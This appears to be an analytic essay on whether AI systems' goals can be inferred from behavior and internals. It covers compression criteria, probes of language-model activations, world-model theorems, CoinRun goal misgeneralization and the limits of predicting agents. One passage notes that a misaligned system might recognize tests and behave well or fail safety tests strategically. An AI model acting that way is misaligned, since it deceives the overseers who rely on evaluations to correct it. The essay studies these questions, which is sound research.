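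Dennett thinks selection works more like the sharpening program. He says philosophers have tended to overlook a kind of regularity that falls between planets obeying the laws of physics and people consulting a rule. Selection favors systems that behave as a good designer would want, so they can end up following a wise rule that isn't written anywhere inside them. Dennett and Churchland also suspect that beliefs and desires seem so clear-cut partly because people report a complicated inner state in separate words, much as the sharpening program gave blurred bars hard edges.

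This is a good answer to anyone who infers explicit rules from rational behavior. It also applies to trained networks such as AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without searching ahead. But it doesn't answer Block, who never required explicit rules. He can agree that selection produces real goals through many kinds of mechanism and still deny that a list of stored answers is one of them.

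The pictures also differ slightly. The original program nearly always puts the edges of the bars at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots, while the sharpening program sometimes puts them at 9, 11 or 19. Ignoring this is sensible for many predictions, as Dennett recommends. But a difference can be reasonable to ignore and still be real, and over enough pictures a description that included this one would be shorter.

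### Counting internal states as data

The criterion could take account of mechanism if its data included internal states. As Millhouse points out, Dennett's view allows this, because a history of a computer's internal states is as much data as a history of its outputs. An observer of the delivery robots would then record the contents of their memories at each junction as well as which way they turn. The planner's memory would fill with possible routes and their lengths, while the other robot's would hold only the position of an entry and the entry itself.

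Surprisingly, this does not rule out the table robot's goal. Its 20,000 entries all point toward the charger. If a planner and a map take 4,000 bits, as in the earlier example, they could generate the whole table with a short addition, so the goal compresses the robot's memory about fivefold. Aunt Bertha's wish for a loan would likewise compress the talking machine's tapes. The goal is a real pattern in the table because an engineer put it there.

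The robots differ in how they respond when someone changes their memories. If an engineer replaces the planner's stored signal, the goal of reaching the new charger predicts all its new turns. The goal doesn't help predict which way the table robot will go after the engineer changes one entry in its table. An adjustable goal would therefore shorten a record of many such changes to the planner, but for the table robot the useful addition would be the rule that it follows its table entries.

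The amended criterion still makes a goal's reality depend on whether the goal compresses some data. But under it, two systems can behave alike in every situation and have different goals, which is what the objector wanted to establish. Premise 3 becomes the weaker claim that there are no facts about goals beyond behavior and mechanism, and many critics would accept that. The analyst must also decide which internal states to record. An atom-by-atom record would need a key to translate atoms into memory contents, as the chess computer in the Game of Life needed a key to translate gliders into moves.

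Some critics would require more than an operative objective. Block imagines a robot whose computer uses a theory of your psychology to work out what you would do, then makes the robot do it. Changing a desire in the computer's description of you would change what the robot pursues, so that desire counts as an operative objective. But Block doubts that manipulating a description of your thoughts amounts to thinking them. If he is right, a system can contain an operative objective without wanting anything.

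### Looking inside trained networks

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a system's internals, though they began with policies rather than mechanisms. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, solved half of them for randomly placed rewards and assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the solved policies from the random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put in some state, which solved policies did less often.

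Xu and Rivera then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token, or piece of text, in each sequence, and others on only one token chosen at random. The sparse feedback was meant to resemble a reward that arrives only when an agent reaches a distant goal. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart from their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. When tested on models trained on a different set of problems, it also placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the other two kinds.

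So the activations carry some trace of how the models were trained, but this falls well short of showing that the models have goals. The link between sparse feedback and goals is only an analogy, and the classifier may have detected only how much feedback each model received. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems really are goal-directed, so they had no independent answer to check the classifier against.

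Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

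The result does not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, as do −2 and −3. The weights 2 and −3 multiply it by −6, as do −2 and 3. No linear classifier can separate the first two pairs from the last two using the raw weights, but multiplying the weights in each pair together does separate them. One method of reading the weights can therefore fail to detect a task that is still encoded in the network. Researchers could also run each network on points from both tasks and see which it does better. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal in the sense at issue, since it takes no actions to bring anything about.

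Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might look for something yellow, and only its surroundings make this a search for cheese. If so, even a perfect reading of its brain would not settle what the mouse is after, though it would still distinguish a mouse that looks for yellow things from one that follows a fixed route.

The most detailed of these studies is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with the whole grid shown as text. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In grids without a door, it picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs.

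The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks used to read particular information from a model's activations. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 percent of the squares, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers used the probe's output as a rough map of the grid as the model represented it, and checked the model's moves against that map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the decoded map.

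This evidence, which behavior alone can't provide, suggests that some of the failures happened because the agent had a poor map, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. But some matches are due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent nearer to the goal, so about half of all moves would be correct even on a map that put the goal in a random place. The share of correct moves was well above half in grids with few walls, at 88.4 percent for the sparsest, but it fell to 37.4 percent in full mazes, where chance matches would also be less common.

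Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned in text, it got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes were decoding plans already in the activations rather than computing routes themselves.

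None of this yet shows that an objective drives the model's choices. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or goal had moved, changing single layers at the probed positions had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model computes about a grid is not very different from showing it another grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore leaves open whether the probed representations cause the model's choices. Representing where the goal square is also differs from having the goal of reaching it, because a model told to avoid the square would need to know its position too.

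### From behavior to a model of the world

Mathematical results offer another way to connect an agent's behavior with what is inside it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal, sees everything in its surroundings and chooses actions. The surroundings have finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

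They prove that the agent's policy then determines a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a robot has to push a door that sometimes opens. An experimenter gives it the goal of either turning left and then seeing the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turning right and then seeing it open more than k times. A competent robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large. If it switches at around 70, the experimenter can infer from its choices alone that the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

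Richens and colleagues also show that the method reveals nothing about agents competent only at goals for the next step. They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to stochastic settings.

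The objection about mechanism depends on what "contain" means. The theorem concerns the policy, so it applies equally to an enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. The experimenter could recover a world model from that table, although the table does no planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term ambiguous and notes that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

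*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to addressing an agent's internal mechanism. Earlier work had shown that an agent could act optimally by keeping track of predictions, but not that it had to. The new theorems show that an agent that does well on average at certain prediction tasks must have a memory that separates histories calling for different predictions. If one beep means the charger is to the north and two beeps mean it is to the south, a robot that later bets well on the direction must be in a different internal state after one beep than after two. This rules out some mechanisms, but a robot could meet the requirement by storing the beeps and looking up the answer in a table.

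An agent's world model also doesn't determine its goal, since the same model of the streets would work for a robot that seeks its charger or one that avoids it. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and looks for the goal. Richens and colleagues take a policy and a set of goals and recover the world model. The experimenter supplies those goals, so their procedure can't reveal a goal of the agent's own.

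If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers what the agent takes the world to be like. The procedure works only if the agent is pursuing the goals that the experimenter gives it, so an observer can use it to learn a system's beliefs only if they already know what the system is trying to do. Without that knowledge, the procedure does not remove the freedom to choose a system's beliefs that McGregor and colleagues exploited.

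## The objection that compression says little about new situations

People usually want to know a system's goal so that they can predict what it will do in new situations. But a fitted objective comes from a record of behavior that may cover only one kind of situation. Critics object that a goal can shorten the description of everything a system has done and still predict its behavior poorly off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in the record. The delivery robot that stores a corner's coordinates is an invented example, but there are real examples among trained networks.

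### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from pixels. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied in every other way, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

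When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities but used them for something other than what it had been rewarded for.

The rate at which an agent gets the coin can hide this, because an agent that pays no attention to the coin will often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent's small lead may only mean that it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

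Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2 percent of levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

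Another of their experiments resembles the maze with red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then faced a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in its training had favored color over shape.

Moving the coin did not fully show whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The trained system also includes a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so someone who looked inside the system and inferred its goal from them would have expected it to stop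 there.

### A memorized route that looked like a goal

Langosco and colleagues use the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and the agent mixture gives its behavior a higher probability than the device mixture does. So some goal has to compress the new behavior, but it can't be the one the designers intended.

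One test of the definition used a small grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. One policy went to the place where the target had been in training. Its path took 14.1 nats to describe with the agent mixture and 30 with the device mixture, which gives odds of about 8 million to 1 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its behavior took 72 nats to describe with the agent mixture and 69 with the device mixture, and the posterior probability that it was an agent was 0.07.

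The definition therefore classified the behavior correctly once the situation had changed. On the original path, however, the policies were indistinguishable. That path took 5.7 nats to encode with the agent mixture and 20.8 with the device mixture, so the odds favored an agent by about 3.6 million to 1, even for the policy that had only memorized a route.

### Odds that more data cannot change

Suppose an observer watches the CoinRun agent only in ordinary levels and compares the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end". In the observer's language the first is 3 bits shorter, so the observer starts with odds of 8 to 1 in its favor. Let pᵢ be the probability of the agent's i-th move if it wants the coin, and qᵢ the probability of the same move if it wants to reach the end. By Bayes' rule,

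odds after n moves = 8 × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ).

While the coin stands at the end, both goals give every move the same probability, so the odds are still 8 to 1 after ten million moves. Watching the delivery robot for longer likewise could not settle whether its goal was the charger or the corner. Each goal saves more bits as the moves accumulate, but the growing savings are no evidence of which goal will predict better when the coin moves.

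Now suppose that the coin moves and the agent runs past it. On three moves the coin is behind the agent, so the goals favor opposite directions, and each goal gives its favored direction a probability of 90 percent. Each of these moves divides the odds in favor of the coin goal by 9. The odds are roughly even after the first move and about 91 to 1 in favor of "reach the end" after the third.

An observer who notes only whether the agent got the coin learns much less. Suppose an agent seeking the coin gets it 90 percent of the time, and one heading for the end runs into it 55 percent of the time. A miss then divides the odds in favor of "get the coin" by 0.45/0.10, or 4.5. That leaves them at 1.8 to 1, so it takes a second miss to reverse them. A success multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6.

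The tie isn't always perfect. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right. Their agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Since location often didn't predict exactly where the cheese was, a careful observer might have noticed the mistake from the training record alone.

A defender of compression can also point to the guarantee that comes with a weighted mixture. An observer who gives "reach the end" a weight of 1/9 needs at most log2 9, or about 3.2, more bits to encode the moves than someone who knew from the start that it was the better description. The observer is therefore badly wrong on only a few moves. This is a strength, but those moves can come at any time, and the bit count treats a mistake about a coin the same as a fatal one.

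### What simplicity predicts

Statistics offers another reason to trust compact descriptions. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, apply a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 to the old problem of drawing a curve through scattered points. The theorem shows how to estimate from the data how well a type of curve will predict. Philosophers had traditionally held that the data don't indicate what form the curve should take, so the choice must rest on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory.

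A model with more adjustable parameters can fit the data more closely, but part of what it fits is noise. Akaike's correction is

estimated predictive score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters,

where the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data.

The delivery robot made 90 of its 100 turns toward its charger's corner. If the observer had picked that corner in advance, the goal hypothesis has one adjustable parameter, the percentage of turns toward the corner. Its log-likelihood is −32.5, and subtracting 1 for the parameter gives a score of −33.5. A rival hypothesis without a goal estimates a separate percentage for each of 20 junctions. If the robot passed each junction five times and the ten exceptions fell at ten different junctions, the rival fits more closely, with a log-likelihood of −25.0, but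 subtracting 20 for its parameters gives a score of −45.0. The scores are rough estimates with so few turns per junction, but they suggest that the goal hypothesis will predict the next 100 turns better, although it fits the recorded ones worse.

This is a good argument for attributing some goal to the robot, but it does not help to choose which one. "Reach the charger" and "reach the corner" both score −33.5. Akaike's formula does not give even a 3-bit preference, because it counts adjustable parameters and not the length of the hypothesis.

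The theorem also concerns new data from the same source, which here means turns in the same town with the charger in the same place. Later work on model selection distinguishes interpolation (prediction within the range of the data) from extrapolation (prediction beyond it). A straight line and a slight curve may agree closely between 0 and 10 but be far apart at 100. Akaike's correction deals with errors in estimating the parameters, which shrink as data accumulate, whereas extrapolation errors may not.

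Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, make a similar point about interventions. The number of ashtrays in a region may accurately predict its cancer rate, but banning ashtrays wouldn't necessarily reduce cancer. They also reject the argument that simpler theories deserve more belief because simple possibilities are more probable to begin with. They call it circular, since a prior bias toward complexity would give the opposite result. The CoinRun observer's odds of 8 to 1 came entirely from a prior bias toward simplicity.

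Their own defense of simplicity is more modest. They prove that, under certain conditions, scientists who always prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence retract fewer theories in the worst case before reaching the truth. The theorem measures simplicity by how few distinct effects a theory predicts, not by how few bits it takes to state, and the rule does not let scientists choose between equally simple theories. Each of the two CoinRun goals predicts one effect that the other does not, so an observer following the rule should arguably suspend judgment until the coin moves.

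### A high score in one part of town

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of MEG, their measure of how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices. It averages over the situations the system actually reaches. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores, for example if their first actions differ and lead to different situations.

Suppose a delivery robot starts between two districts that mirror each other, with a charger in each. If it enters the western district, it takes the better of two turns at each of the next 99 junctions. If it enters the eastern one, it turns at random. A robot that always goes west first has a MEG of 99 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, toward reaching a charger, which is the highest possible score for those 99 turns. A robot that always goes east first, but has the same policy at every later junction, has a MEG of 0,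 the lowest possible score.

The scores correctly describe what each robot does, but they are a poor guide to what either would do if someone carried it across town. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a spurious goal may predict behavior well in one set of situations just because it correlates with the true goal there. They cite Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent would have the same MEG toward the coin as toward the end of the level as long as the coin stayed there.

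To calculate MEG, an analyst needs more than a passive record of behavior, because they must be able to run other policies in the environment and see what happens. These runs show how the environment would respond to other policies, but not how the system itself would respond to a change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They also think that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms might let analysts infer its goals in a way that holds up in new situations, though they consider that research immature.

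### Adding experiments to the record

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes interventions part of the definition of an agent by defining it as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

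In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The squares are icy, so it moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore always choose right. So will a mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square, and so will one that just turns right out of habit. An experimenter can distinguish the three by moving the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, or by changing the ice, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75.

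| Mouse | Choice after the cheese moves | Choice after the ice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | Left | Left |
| Wants the right-hand square | Right | Left |
| Turns right out of habit | Right | Right |

The mouse has to know about the change, so the experimenter leaves it in place for many trials and records the mouse's choices once they have settled. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such results to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

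They criticize the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues for two reasons. When a system has only a few possible behaviors, the description of what it does is already too short for a goal to shorten. And because compression depends only on what the system actually does, it may classify the rock as an agent. The second criticism is weak as it stands, because "it lies still" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe". The three mice illustrate it better. Their ordinary records are the same, so no description of those records can show which mouse cares about cheese.

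Kenton and colleagues say that under this definition a trained policy is generally not an agent, because after training it no longer adapts when its actions have different effects. They do count the policy together with its training process as an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to produce agents that sought it. The training process and the network together therefore seem to be directed at the coin, even though the finished network, trained without those random placements, runs past it. This may correctly explain where the network's apparent purpose came from, but anyone predicting the finished network's behavior needs to know that it will run past the coin.

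A defender of compression can use the experiments without accepting the definition. The data would then include how the finished system behaves with the coin moved, the wall open and the controls reversed, and a goal would have to shorten the description of all of it. This answers the objection for every situation someone has tried. If an observer starts with 1,000 candidate goals and each experiment eliminates half of the remaining ones, ten experiments are enough to narrow them to one. But the right goal has to be on the list, and someone has to think of experiments in which it leads to different predictions from its rivals.

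According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, earlier work showed that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The agent must maximize its utility, see everything relevant and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Also, if a system can recognize experiments, its behavior in them may not be representative of its behavior elsewhere. The same paper notes that a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, when doing so serves those goals.

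### Counting everything the system would do

Another reply is to define the data as everything the system would do in any possible situation, in line with Belrose and Pope's claim that goals supervene on behavior. No behavior is then off-distribution. Moving the coin can't overturn a goal that compresses this record, because the record already includes levels with the coin in other places.

This keeps the criterion viable as an account of what goals are but makes it much harder to use as a test, because nobody has the complete record. An observer can still find evidence against a goal by watching the system in a new situation, and can gain some confidence if the goal keeps predicting well in very different situations. That confidence depends on how varied the situations are rather than on how many bits are saved.

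The reply also creates a problem for the bit count. For Dennett's chess computer, the program gave a shorter description than the goal once the record was long enough, and a record of all possible behavior is the longest possible. An exact description of the mechanism will usually compress such a record better than an approximate goal. A defender could avoid this by limiting the record or giving most situations very little weight, but the result would then depend on which situations the defender thinks are important.

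Predictions about new situations often rest on something other than compression. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random starting points misgeneralized in the same way. Someone who had seen one of them run past the coin could therefore expect the next to do so too, without having seen that agent in any altered level. That prediction depends on knowing how the agents were produced, which records of their behavior in training would not show on their own.

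### When the goal is known but the choice is not

Both replies suggest that predicting a system mainly requires finding the right goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this may not be enough. Their observer knows the agent's utility function and can assume that the agent does whatever it expects to be best. The agent also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer lacks only the agent's causal model, which determines what the agent expects to happen when something other than its decision changes.

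Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. Forty percent of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for 60 percent of all patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them high blood pressure. Two causal models described in the example fit the training data perfectly.

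| | Success in training | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one with the second would choose treatment 0. The two AIs have the same goal and the same record, and both predict the training data correctly. Their models differ only about the 60 percent of patients whose blood pressure was not high before. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high.

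Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the record establishes. Among patients who already had high blood pressure, treatment 1 worked for all and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 when averaged over all patients. The other 60 percent could raise or lower that advantage by up to 0.6. The AI's estimate of the advantage must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90 percent of patients had already had high blood pressure and the known advantage were still 0.2, the remaining 10 percent could not reverse it, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

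The results partly support the proposal to add experiments. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds become tighter if the agent is also known to predict correctly in other environments where experimenters have intervened. But if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed and the observer doesn't know how it changed, the record rules out nothing, however long it is. Defining the goal over all possible behavior doesn't help, because the observer can't infer the missing behavior even if they know the goal.

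A defender of compression could object that these bounds give equal weight to every model that fits the data, however contrived, and that shorter models deserve more. The two medical models are about the same length, so weighting by length would not help here. It could narrow the range in other cases, but the extra precision would come from the observer's choice of code, as the odds of 8 to 1 did in CoinRun.

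The range widens further if the observer knows only a fitted objective and the AI acts on a different one. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 percent of the time when that outcome is good. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. With no assumption about how the two objectives are related, it could range from −1 to 1, and the observer could not use the record to predict which treatment the AI will choose.
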